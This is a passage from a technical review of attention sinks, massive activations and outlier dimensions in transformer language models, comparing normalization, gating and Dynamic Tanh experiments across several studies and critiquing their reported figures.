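Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested how spikes relate to sinks in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Llama 3 8B. The first test compared the layer where the largest entry at the start-of-text marker jumps the most with the layer where attention to the marker jumps the most. The spike came two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. This is evidence against attention building up the spike, but the order alone does not show that spikes cause sinks.

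In the second test, Li set the three largest spike channels to zero or to their median for that layer at every layer boundary. The table shows the average attention to the first token and the Kreiss constant, which indicates how much a head's attention pattern could temporarily amplify differences between tokens if a model applied it repeatedly. A value of 1 means no amplification.

| Model | Attention to first token, intact | With clamped channels | Kreiss constant, intact | With clamped channels |
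|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 1.94 | 2.40 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.640 | 0.713 | 1.63 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 1.41 | 7.44 |

Clamping the spike channels removed the sinks only in Llama. Clamping three random channels in Llama had no visible effect, so the result is specific to the spike channels. Li concludes that models with RMSNorm and full rotary position encoding create sinks through a few channels, while LayerNorm models create them in some other way.

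If Li's published figures are averages over all positions, clamping seems to have made nearly all attention in Llama uniform instead of removing only the sinks. Li calls the effect surgical because the average attention of tokens to themselves changed only from 0.047 to 0.044, and to the previous token from 0.046 to 0.040. But in texts of 128 tokens, perfectly uniform attention would give average shares of 0.042 to the first token, 0.042 to the token itself and 0.035 to the previous one. Clamping also raised the average entropy from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, and perfectly uniform attention would give 3.88.

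The clamped Llama model had also stopped working as a language model. Its loss was 14.1, worse than the 11.8 it would get by assigning every token in its vocabulary the same probability. But this breakdown does not explain the difference between the models, since loss also rose sharply in GPT-2 and Pythia, whose sinks survived. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing only the massive activations does little harm to GPT-2, so the damage there probably comes from clamping the same channels at ordinary tokens.

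Spikes may still matter to attention in LayerNorm models even though the sinks survived, because Li clamped only three channels. If the first token has a fourth or fifth unusually large entry, that entry would dominate after normalization once the other three are gone, and the token would still have a nearly constant key. The experiment used eight text sequences, and the three models differ in size and position encoding as well as in normalization. Clamping the same number of channels in several LayerNorm and RMSNorm models of similar size would better test Li's explanation.

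### What sinks may be useful for

According to one account, a sink lets an attention head contribute almost nothing. Softmax makes the head's attention shares add up to 1, so the head cannot ignore every token, but it can attend to one with a small value vector. Gu and colleagues gave small models a learned key with a value vector fixed at zero, and the sinks moved from the first token to this key. When they made the fixed value vector long enough, the sinks moved back to the first token. This is good evidence that the sink's key mainly serves to absorb attention without adding content. Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise interpret sinks as gates, because sinks largely disappear when heads have explicit gates that depend on the current token.

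Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit over-mixing. Attention averages information across tokens, and too many rounds of averaging could make their vectors indistinguishable. The researchers derive an upper bound on how much a change in one token can affect another after many layers. The bound sums the products of attention shares along every path between the two. Since the first token cannot attend to later ones, attention to it carries no information about the rest of the text. If every head gives this sink 90 percent of its attention, paths that stay among the other tokens for three successive layers carry only 0.1³, or a thousandth, of the total weight.

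This argument depends on the residual connection. With attention alone, a sink would make all tokens alike sooner, because each would turn into a copy of the first. Li multiplied GPT-2's average attention patterns across its 12 layers, and the measure of remaining differences between tokens fell to 0.0005, faster than with shuffled patterns. When each layer gave half the weight to the token itself, as a rough stand-in for the residual connection, the measure fell only to 0.41.

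Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in a trained model, Gemma 7B, by changing a single word in a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start-of-text marker. However, Gemma 7B predicts text badly without this marker, so some of the extra spread may occur because the model no longer works properly.

The over-mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80 percent of heads form strong sinks. But among the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, sinks became more pronounced with size only in Pythia. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found about the same share of sink heads with maximum training lengths of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and far fewer when they computed the training loss only at late positions. They conclude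 that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. Absorbing this attention could still reduce mixing, but their findings do not fit the prediction that longer contexts make sinks more necessary.

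## Dimensions that rescale all the others in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, but many language models also have outlier dimensions, which are large at almost every token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), a group led by Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that these dimensions mainly serve to rescale the rest of the vector. A large entry increases RMSNorm's divisor, which shrinks all the other entries. The researchers call this outlier-driven rescaling. An outlier's magnitude carries information about the text only if it varies between tokens, in which case it stores how much to shrink the other entries.

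### Outliers in four large models

Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through four models and averaged the residual stream and the attention patterns over all layers.

| Model | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | Yes, above 1,000 in dimensions 1423 and 1806 | Yes, dimension 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weaker | No, the largest activation is 38.5 | Yes, dimension 1572 |
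| GPT-OSS | None at real tokens | None found | Yes |

Qwen3-Next has learned gates in its attention sublayers, and GPT-OSS has learned sinks, which absorb attention that would otherwise go to a real token. Both changes reduce attention sinks and massive activations, but the outlier dimensions remain, so they probably have a different cause. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reached the same conclusion about GPT-2 Medium, where certain dimensions are large at every position and largest at the first. The separation also appears in a 290-million-parameter model in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026). Normalizing the model's queries and keys reduced a measure of concentration at the start token from 1.01 to 0.13, but a measure of fixed-dimension outliers fell proportionally less, from 28.3 to 6.8.

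Massive activations can still occur in outlier dimensions. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 has a massive activation at the first token and large activations at most others, whereas the outlier dimensions in the Llama 2 models contained no massive activations.

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) conflicts with the result for GPT-OSS. It reports a peak of 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version, at a token whose median entry was 5.94, which easily meets the usual criterion for a massive activation. Qiu and colleagues averaged over layers, but this is unlikely to have hidden such a peak, because Chen and colleagues found that activations in GPT-OSS rise sharply and then stay high over many layers. The two teams may have tested different sizes of GPT-OSS or counted different tokens. Until someone resolves this conflict, GPT-OSS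 is weak evidence that learned sinks remove massive activations.

### How one large entry shrinks the others

Let A be the size of the outlier and E the sum of the squares of all the other entries. RMSNorm turns an ordinary entry xᵢ into

γᵢ xᵢ / √( (A² + E)/d )

This is smaller than it would be without the outlier by a factor of about √(1 + A²/E). *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same factor for massive activations in video-generation models.

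In the following example, a vector has 4,096 dimensions and every entry except the outlier is 1. The gain is 1 for the ordinary dimensions and 0.006 for the outlier dimension. Qiu and colleagues give 0.006 as a typical gain for such outlier dimensions, compared with a mean gain of about 1.

| Outlier | rms | Other entries after RMSNorm | Outlier before the gain | Outlier after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
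| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45.3 | 0.27 |
| 640 | 10.05 | 0.0995 | 63.7 | 0.38 |
| 1,280 | 20.02 | 0.0499 | 63.9 | 0.38 |

With an outlier of 640, normalization divides the other entries by about 10. Doubling the outlier to 1,280 halves them again but barely changes its own normalized value, which cannot exceed √4,096, or 64. Almost all the information the next sublayer receives about the outlier's size is therefore in how small the other entries have become. Entropy neurons use the same effect at the final normalization, where it makes the output less confident.

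How much an outlier shrinks the other entries during normalization depends on its size relative to theirs. In a vector with 4,096 dimensions, Qwen3-Next's maximum activation of 38.5 would shrink the others by a factor of only 1.17 if they were all 1, but by 6.1 if they were all 0.1. A model whose largest activation is small can therefore still rely on rescaling if its other activations are much smaller.

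In the third row, the small gain reduces the outlier's share of the normalized vector's length from 99.5 percent to about 6 percent. Qiu and colleagues compare this with attention sinks, which reduce the attention to every other token but add little to the output.

They also prove a bound. Let r = A/|x| be the outlier's share of the vector's length, and suppose that its gain is at most δ times the largest gain, γ_max. If there is only one outlier dimension, then

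rms(output) ≤ γ_max √( 1 − r² + δ²r² )

The bound falls as r increases if δ is below 1. For the outlier of 640, r² is 0.990 and the bound is 0.0997. The example reaches this bound exactly, because all its other gains are equal. If the outlier had the same gain as the rest, δ would be 1 and the bound would be γ_max whatever the outlier's size. The ordinary entries would still shrink, but the outlier would make up for the length they lost.

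### Whether later layers ignore the outlier

Qiu and colleagues trained a 24.6-billion-parameter model in which dimension 304 was the outlier. Its gain was far from 1 in every layer and as low as 0.004, while most other gains were close to 1. This is good evidence that the model suppresses the outlier after it has affected the divisor.

Weight matrices can also do this, by giving large dimensions less weight. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, studied three Llama models and Qwen3 1.7B. They selected dimensions in which any token's entry exceeded five times the median, a loose criterion that can include both outlier dimensions and spike channels. These dimensions were still larger than the others after normalization. This can happen even with a tiny gain. In the example, 0.38 is almost four times 0.0995. The value, query and MLP input matrices gave the selected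 dimensions less weight than nearly all others, but the key matrix reduced their weight only modestly.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this read-blindness, but the suppression is only partial. According to their published scores, even in the layer where the suppression was strongest, the value matrix typically gave a selected dimension 28 to 43 percent of the average squared weight. They then trained a 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model whose value matrix had to treat all dimensions equally. Its largest activation fell only from 2,270 to 2,120, and the query and MLP matrices still suppressed the large dimensions.

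Gains can also enlarge outliers. Raman and colleagues found that the gain in LLaMA-13B's first normalization layer creates many outlier channels that are absent from the layer's input. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that the gains of outlier dimensions in BERT are among the largest or smallest in a layer. So the small gains in Qiu and colleagues' models are not a general rule.

At least in the last layer, some outlier dimensions contribute directly to the prediction as well as rescaling the other dimensions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined last-layer dimensions that have extreme values for most inputs in several language models. It found that these dimensions raise the scores of frequent words, and that the other dimensions counteract this when a frequent word would not fit the context.

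### Tests on models with two billion parameters

Qiu and colleagues trained variants of a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens each. In some, they clipped the residual stream, replacing any value above a threshold with the threshold. They did this in an ordinary model and in one with gated attention, which has fewer attention sinks and massive activations.

They also tried two changes to RMSNorm. PreAffine multiplies the input by a learned vector λ₁ before normalization:

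PreAffine(x) = RMSNorm(λ₁ ⊙ x)

If λ₁ is large in one dimension, that dimension can raise the divisor without being very large in the residual stream. GatedNorm instead multiplies the normalized vector y by a gate:

GatedNorm(x) = sigmoid( W_up SiLU(W_down y) ) ⊙ y, with y = RMSNorm(x)

The sigmoid function keeps each gate value between 0 and 1. The two matrices are narrow (W_down reduces y to 16 numbers), and all the gates together add 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2 percent of the model.

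| Model | Largest activation | Final loss | Change from its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6,000 | 1.964 | |
| Ordinary, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| Ordinary, clipped at 100 or 10 | | diverged | |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 | |
| Gated, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |
| Gated, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |
| Gated, with PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | −0.003 |
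| Gated, with GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | −0.006 |

The divergence is weak evidence about outlier dimensions, because clipping the ordinary model also limits its massive activations. The gated model is a better test, and it trained successfully even when no activation could exceed 10. Its loss was 0.003 higher than without clipping, which is about 0.3 percent in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues give a single loss for each configuration, so this difference could be partly chance. A threshold of 10 may also have cut off some ordinary activations.

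Clipping doesn't strictly prevent rescaling, because a model could keep the same ratio between the outlier and the other entries by writing the others at a smaller scale. An outlier of 10 among entries of about 0.016 has the same effect as an outlier of 640 among entries of 1. It is unknown whether the clipped model did this.

Qiu and colleagues got similar results by changing the MLPs. When they replaced the SiLU in SwiGLU with a sigmoid, which cannot exceed 1, the largest activation in the ordinary model fell from 6,000 to 1,300 and the loss rose by 0.011. In a model with both gated attention and GatedNorm, the same replacement lowered the loss by 0.003. This fits the idea that a model needs large activations only when it has no other way to rescale, though the sigmoid changes more than the size of the outliers.

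PreAffine moved part of the outlier into the weights. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, λ₁ reached 7.19 in dimension 1326, where the gain after normalization was 0.06. With that λ₁, an entry of 89 in the residual stream affects the divisor as much as an entry of 640 would without PreAffine. The largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988. With GatedNorm, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73, so the model no longer suppressed any dimension strongly.

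### Larger models and an outside trial

GatedNorm also helped in larger models. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, it raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, while PreAffine raised it to 53.0. Nearly 40 percent of GatedNorm's gain came from one mathematics test, where the score rose by 8.8 points. In a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, GatedNorm raised the average from 41.7 to 43.1, and PreAffine raised it to 42.9.

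Smaller outliers help when developers store weights and activations in four bits per number. Four bits can represent at most 16 levels, and a single huge value spreads these levels so far apart that ordinary values become indistinguishable. With four-bit rounding and a standard method for reducing the damage, the larger model lost 1.2 points with GatedNorm, 1.5 without it and 2.8 with PreAffine. PreAffine probably did worst because the large values still appear inside the normalization.

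Yandex tried GatedNorm while developing the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* and had less success. Activations became smaller, but outliers remained. Combining the gate with Attention Residuals stabilized the activations without visible loss of performance but slowed training by about 5 percent. Yandex instead adopted a penalty on large outputs from the mixture-of-experts layers.

### A constant or a gain control

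Qiu's 2026 ICML talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, calls outliers essential mechanisms for rescaling. The experiments support the claim that outliers rescale other entries, but they don't show whether models use them to rescale different tokens by different amounts.

If an outlier in a 4,096-dimensional vector is 640 at every token, it adds 640²/4,096, or 100, to the squared rms. This has the same effect as setting ε, the small constant in RMSNorm's denominator, to 100. If the outlier dominates the vector, the divisor is nearly the same for every token, and a model could do without the outlier by merging a constant divisor into its weights.

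Such an outlier would still matter for magnitude codes, because a constant outlier dimension could serve as a large reference component that keeps the magnitudes of the other entries readable after normalization. In the example, doubling the ordinary entries from 1 to 2 while the outlier stays at 640 raises their normalized values from 0.0995 to 0.196.

If the outlier varied instead, it would act as a gain control. A token with an outlier of 1,280 would pass on its ordinary content at half the strength of a token with an outlier of 640. An earlier layer could then set how much of a token's content later layers receive.

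Qiu and colleagues published averages over tokens but not the spread between tokens, so their measurements can't show whether the outlier dimensions' values are constant or vary from token to token. They describe these dimensions as independent of particular inputs, which suggests constant values, but they also argue that a network can control the output's norm by changing the outlier's size. PreAffine is compatible with both possibilities, because its learned vector is the same for every token but multiplies whatever variation the outlier dimension still has.

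One of their comparisons comes closer to testing gain control. They replaced the separate gate values for each dimension with one value per token, which is the same kind of adjustment that a variable outlier provides. This reduced the outliers about as much as the full gate did, but the loss stayed close to the baseline's. Rescaling whole tokens therefore seems able to replace the outliers, while GatedNorm's improvement in loss probably comes from adjusting dimensions separately. The comparison would be more conclusive if they had reported how much the gate varied between tokens, since a nearly constant gate might have worked just as well.

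Older models provide some evidence of variation. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) found that the size of outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa correlates with how often a token occurs in the training data, most strongly in the middle layers. Both models use post-norm, so their outliers may work differently from those in Qwen3.

The spread of the raw values could also be misleading, because normalization cancels any variation that scales the whole vector. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured outlier severity from the means and standard deviations of activations across tokens. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, normalizing each token's vector before measuring raised the severity by a median factor of 5.3. Differences in length between vectors had apparently hidden how consistent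 the outliers were relative to the rest of each vector.

Experiments should therefore measure r, the outlier's share of each token's length. The averaging test used on massive activations would also work here, with the outlier at every token replaced by a value that gives the average r. If the loss did not rise, the model would need only a constant r.

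## Models trained without massive activations

Llama 2 7B stops working when researchers set its massive activations to zero, but it was trained with them. A model that never had them might perform just as well. Several teams have tested this by changing the architecture and training models from scratch.

### Giving attention an explicit bias

Sun, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if massive activations serve to give attention a constant term, a model that can learn this term directly should not need them. They added a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ to every attention head of GPT-2. These vectors are the same for every text, and every token can attend to them. If q is the query, sᵢ the score of token i and d the dimension of the head, the output becomes

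output = ( Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ + exp(s′) v′ ) / ( Σ exp(sᵢ) + exp(s′) ), with s′ = q · k′/√d

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" compares three small GPT-2 models, each trained for 50,000 steps: a standard one, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, and one with explicit attention biases. All three finished with a validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this a perplexity, but it is far too low for one and is a plausible loss for GPT-2. Only the model with explicit biases had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually with depth, and most of its attention went to the biases' learned keys, even in the first layer.

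The researchers also tried three other kinds of bias, and massive activations formed with all of them. One was a learned vector added to each head's output, which supplies a constant but no extra position to receive unwanted attention. Another was an extra learned entry in the queries and keys.

The remaining design fixes k′ and v′ at zero. The score s′ is then always 0, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator, hence the name softmax-off-by-one. A head can then output almost nothing if all its real scores are far below 0. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the real scores would have to be about −9 for the zero key to receive 90 percent of the attention. Many ordinary scores in Llama 2 7B are negative, so it is unclear why GPT-2 did not use this option.

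Gu and colleagues tested the key and the value separately in Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens and again counted sinks using the 30 percent threshold.

| Attention design | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 18.2% | 3.73 | Yes |
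| Learned sink token | 74.1% | 0% | 3.72 | Yes, at the sink token |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 | No |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 | No |
| Learned value only | | 17.5% | 3.73 | Yes |

A learned key is enough to replace the massive activations, even if its value vector is zero. The massive activations persisted when the key was also zero, as in softmax-off-by-one. The two results come from different architectures, but together they suggest that the key must be learned so that it can match the model's queries.

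A sink token takes over as the attention sink, but it does not remove massive activations because it occupies an ordinary position in the residual stream. Each layer must compute the token's key from its normalized vector, and a massive activation keeps that vector nearly constant. A learned key enters each attention head directly, without passing through the residual stream or its normalization.

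Massive activations returned when Gu and colleagues increased the norm of the learned key's fixed value vector enough that the sinks moved back to the first token. In one of the most extreme cases, 1.5 percent of heads had a sink on the learned key and 25.9 percent had one on the first token. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.73 in all these runs, so the models predicted text about equally well with and without massive activations. However, the models came to depend on whatever replaced them. Removing a learned sink token, or a learned key and value, after training made performance much worse.

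### Changing the normalization of a 7B model

The results from small models might not hold for larger ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one part of the design at a time. The paper reports a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but its listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, amount to only 10 billion. The sink ratio uses the same 30 percent threshold, applied here to any position in the first half of a 64-token text.

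| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on block outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| RMSNorm on block outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

None of the changes made perplexity worse. The improvement from 10.1 to 9.8 is a drop of 0.03 in loss. A difference of 0.1 in perplexity is only 0.01 in loss and could be chance, since the paper gives a single result for each design.

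The extra RMSNorm (a design called sandwich normalization) limits what a block can write:

x′ = x + RMSNorm(F(RMSNorm(x)))

With gains of 1, no entry of a block's output can exceed √4,096, or 64, so a single MLP cannot write a spike of several thousand. Reaching 520 requires either contributions from at least nine blocks or gains above 1.

The sandwich model is weak evidence that sinks can form without spikes, because an activation of 520 can still work in the same way as a larger one. If the other entries have an rms of 1, the spike makes up 99 percent of the vector's length. Two tokens with this spike and unrelated content elsewhere would have a cosine similarity of 0.985 after normalization, so their keys would be nearly the same. Gemma 2 models also use the sandwich arrangement of normalization layers, and they still develop massive activations.

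Normalizing queries and keys provides better evidence. This model also normalizes block outputs, but instead of block inputs it normalizes only the queries and keys, after the linear maps produce them. The largest activation fell to 92, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues take as confirmation that spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys.

The order of operations may explain this. In a pre-norm model, a spike has to dominate all 4,096 entries of the stream. Here, as in QKV-Norm, the key matrix can discard most of the vector before normalization, so a much smaller signal can dominate what remains. Large spikes may also have become harmful. Without input normalization, the value matrix and the MLP receive the stream at its actual size, so a spike of several thousand could overwhelm them. The experiment changed both conditions at once, so it cannot separate these explanations.

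Dynamic Tanh replaces normalization with a function that treats each entry separately. Qiu and colleagues give it as

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, and α is a learned factor that sets how large an entry must be to approach those limits. In the earlier example, RMSNorm reduced an entry of 0.2 to 0.006 because the same vector contained spikes of 2,000 and 1,000. With α at 0.5, γ at 1 and β at 0, Dynamic Tanh turns that entry into 0.10 regardless of the spikes. Both spikes become 1, and an entry of 10 would become 0.9999. Raising an entry above about 10 therefore barely changes the output, and no entry can shrink the others.

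Unlike RMSNorm, Dynamic Tanh preserves information about the length of its input vector. Doubling an entry from 0.2 to 0.4 raises its output from 0.10 to 0.20. The next sublayer could therefore read information stored in magnitude directly, as long as the values stay small enough that tanh does not saturate.

The Dynamic Tanh model had the highest sink ratio of the four. Its heads still used the first token as a fixed reference point, though Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not identify how the heads distinguished it from other tokens. Post-norm models also have sinks without massive activations in the residual stream. In a small post-norm model, Gu and colleagues found sinks in 13.5 percent of heads. The first token's vector became very large inside each block, but the normalization at the end of the block scaled it back down before the next one.

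### Feed-forward blocks, head size and gates

Changing the feed-forward blocks, which are MLPs in most transformers, did not prevent sinks or large activations.

| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Two layers with GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

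GELU is a smooth activation function without SwiGLU's multiplicative gate. Blocks with either function can create a spike in a single step, while linear and attention blocks need several layers to build one up. This probably explains why the linear and attention blocks produce smaller activations. The GELU model had far more sinks than the SwiGLU model, although its largest activation was slightly smaller and its perplexity was the same.

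The dimension of each attention head mattered more. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied it while either keeping 32 heads, so that smaller heads also reduced overall attention capacity, or using more heads when each was smaller, to keep the total at 4,096 dimensions.

| Head dimension | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink ratio, 32 heads | 4.1% | 9.8% | 27.9% | 37.7% | 46.0% |
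| Largest activation, 32 heads | 291 | 315 | 829 | 2,112 | 3,818 |
| Sink ratio, fixed total | 11.0% | 30.8% | 41.1% | 44.1% | 46.0% |
| Largest activation, fixed total | 1,205 | 1,750 | 1,916 | 2,523 | 3,818 |

They explain this by how much room a head has to separate the sink's key from all other keys. Two random vectors typically have a cosine of about ±0.35 in 8 dimensions, but only ±0.09 in 128. In a small head, many ordinary keys therefore match a query by chance, which makes it harder for one fixed key to stand out. Small heads are not a good way to avoid massive activations, however, because perplexity rose to 11.3 with 32 heads of dimension 8 and was still 10.7 with 512 such heads.

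Gated attention removed most sinks and large activations without this drawback. It multiplies the attention output by learned factors that depend on the current token's vector.

| Gates | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One for each dimension | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |

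If a head has its own gate, the gate can keep the head's output small without a sink. A shared gate cannot suppress one head's output without suppressing the others', so many heads continue to use sinks. Gates that were constant, or that depended only on a token's position or embedding, hardly reduced sinks or massive activations. The sink ratio with these gates was 31 to 44 percent, and the largest activation was still between 1,755 and 1,966.

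The effect was smaller in Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models, which still had outlier dimensions. These models were also trained with a learning rate 14 times as high, which could have made the outliers larger.

Sigmoid attention needs no separate gate, because it gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights add up to 1, so a head can ignore every token. Gu and colleagues found that in models with a billion parameters, it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 percent and prevented massive activations. The loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

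Large activations can also occur with few sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the training loss only from position 1,024 onward, the largest activation rose to 38,470 while the sink ratio fell to 13.0 percent. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. But they measured sinks in texts of 64 tokens, and the training loss did not cover any of those positions, so the sink ratio may not describe how the model behaves in longer texts.

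### Conflicting results for Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh performed badly in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Training diverged rapidly at the learning rate of their RMSNorm baseline, so they tried four values from 0.0005 to 0.004. Without gates, the model converged only at 0.0005.

| Model | Learning rate | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| RMSNorm, gated attention | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
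| Dynamic Tanh | 0.001 | | diverged |
| Dynamic Tanh | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| Dynamic Tanh, gated attention | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| Dynamic Tanh, gated attention and gated tanh | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |

According to the paper, Dynamic Tanh without gates raised the loss by 0.259 compared with the ordinary RMSNorm model. But the losses listed for these two models differ by 0.252, and 0.259 is the gap between Dynamic Tanh without gates and the RMSNorm model with gated attention. With either figure, perplexity was almost 30 percent higher.

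Gating largely fixed the problems with Dynamic Tanh. With gated attention, the Dynamic Tanh model trained stably even at the baseline's learning rate, but it did best at a learning rate of 0.002, where its loss was 0.084 higher than that of the RMSNorm model with the same gates. Adding a second gate after the tanh reduced the gap between the corresponding models to 0.018. The Dynamic Tanh model's loss was then 1.969, only 0.005 higher than that of the ordinary RMSNorm model without gates.

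The two studies differ in many ways besides their results:

| | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Layers and width | 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions | 28 layers, 2,048 dimensions |
| Training tokens | 100 billion (or 10 billion) | 120 billion |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Learning rate with Dynamic Tanh | 0.0003, as far as the paper indicates | 0.0005 |
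| Change in loss from Dynamic Tanh | −0.01 | +0.25 |

Model size is unlikely to explain the conflict, because the larger model trained without trouble. Size could explain it only if Dynamic Tanh became easier to train as models grew.

The difference in learning rates matters more. Qiu and colleagues trained the baseline at almost nine times the learning rate of the Dynamic Tanh model, and they do not report an RMSNorm model at the lower rate of 0.0005. In the 7B pre-norm models, reducing the learning rate to an eighth of the best value raised perplexity from 10.0 to 11.8, an increase of 0.17 in loss. If the 2B baseline were equally sensitive, the lower learning rate alone would explain about two thirds of the gap. This estimate is rough because the models and training runs are so different.

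Still, an architecture that trains only at low learning rates has a disadvantage. The 7B experiment could not have revealed it, because its learning rate was lower than any that Qiu and colleagues tried. If the 7B models were trained on only 10 billion tokens, the runs may also have been too short for a difference in final quality to appear.

The two teams may not have used exactly the same function either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not give a formula for Dynamic Tanh, and neither paper reports the starting value of α. A large starting value makes many entries saturate from the beginning, while a small one shrinks everything the sublayers receive, so whether training succeeds could depend on this value.

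A decisive comparison would use the same model design, dataset, number of training tokens and version of Dynamic Tanh throughout, including the starting value of α. It would train models with RMSNorm and with Dynamic Tanh at the same set of learning rates, with several runs at each rate, and compare them at equal rates and at the best rate for each. Repeating the runs with gates would show whether gating helps Dynamic Tanh specifically or just makes high learning rates possible.

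### By-product or one way of rescaling

Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard massive activations as a by-product of pre-norm, which lets spikes accumulate and turns them into a constant that attention heads can use as a sink. Models may learn this solution simply because pre-norm makes it possible. The strongest argument for this view is that many different changes reduce massive activations with little or no loss of performance: learned keys, output normalization, query-key normalization and gates for individual heads. If the view is right, Llama 2 7B collapses when its massive activations are set to zero only because its weights had adapted to them.

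Qiu and colleagues consider outliers one way for a model to rescale its other activations, which it needs to do somehow. On this view, the replacements succeed because they also rescale activations. Gates do this explicitly, and a head can shrink its output by attending to a learned key.

Their best evidence is that gates help far more with Dynamic Tanh, which cannot rescale activations the way RMSNorm does. Gated attention lowered the loss by 0.175 with Dynamic Tanh and by 0.007 with RMSNorm, although the 0.175 includes the benefit of a higher learning rate. Placing the gate after the normalization step gives a cleaner comparison, because the learning rate stayed the same, and it lowered the loss by 0.072 with Dynamic Tanh and by 0.006 with RMSNorm. If gates were only a general improvement, they should have helped about equally in both cases.

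Neither view implies that a model needs activations in the thousands, but they differ on whether a model can do without rescaling. The 7B Dynamic Tanh model only partly tests this. Qiu and colleagues classify Dynamic Tanh without gates as having no rescaling in either normalization or attention, but 61 percent of the heads in the 7B model had a sink, which can shrink a head's output through the softmax. The model's good perplexity is therefore evidence that a model doesn't need to rescale the whole vector during normalization, but not that it can do without rescaling in attention.

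One of Qiu and colleagues' results has a similar problem. Their model with linear attention, which has no softmax, reached a loss of 1.933 with a largest activation of 510, compared with 1.964 and 6,000 for the ordinary model. They list it, too, as having no rescaling in attention, but the design they cite for it, Gated Delta Networks, has its own gates.

The idea that models need rescaling is hard to refute because rescaling can take so many forms. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why it would be necessary. Rescaling might matter only during training, by keeping sublayer outputs at a manageable size when the learning rate is high. Or the trained model might use it to adjust tokens by different amounts, in which case the scale would carry information. Researchers could test the first possibility by recording the size of sublayer outputs in a Dynamic Tanh model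 shortly before it diverges. They could test the second by replacing each gate in a trained model with its average and measuring how much the loss rises.

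## How training sets the size of massive activations

Normalization cancels most of a massive activation's size when a model makes a prediction, so the forward pass doesn't explain why the largest activation in Llama 2 7B is about 2,600 instead of 500 or 10,000. Researchers have looked for the explanation in training, both in the gradients that reach a sink token and in the optimizer that turns gradients into weight updates.

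### How a sink collects gradients

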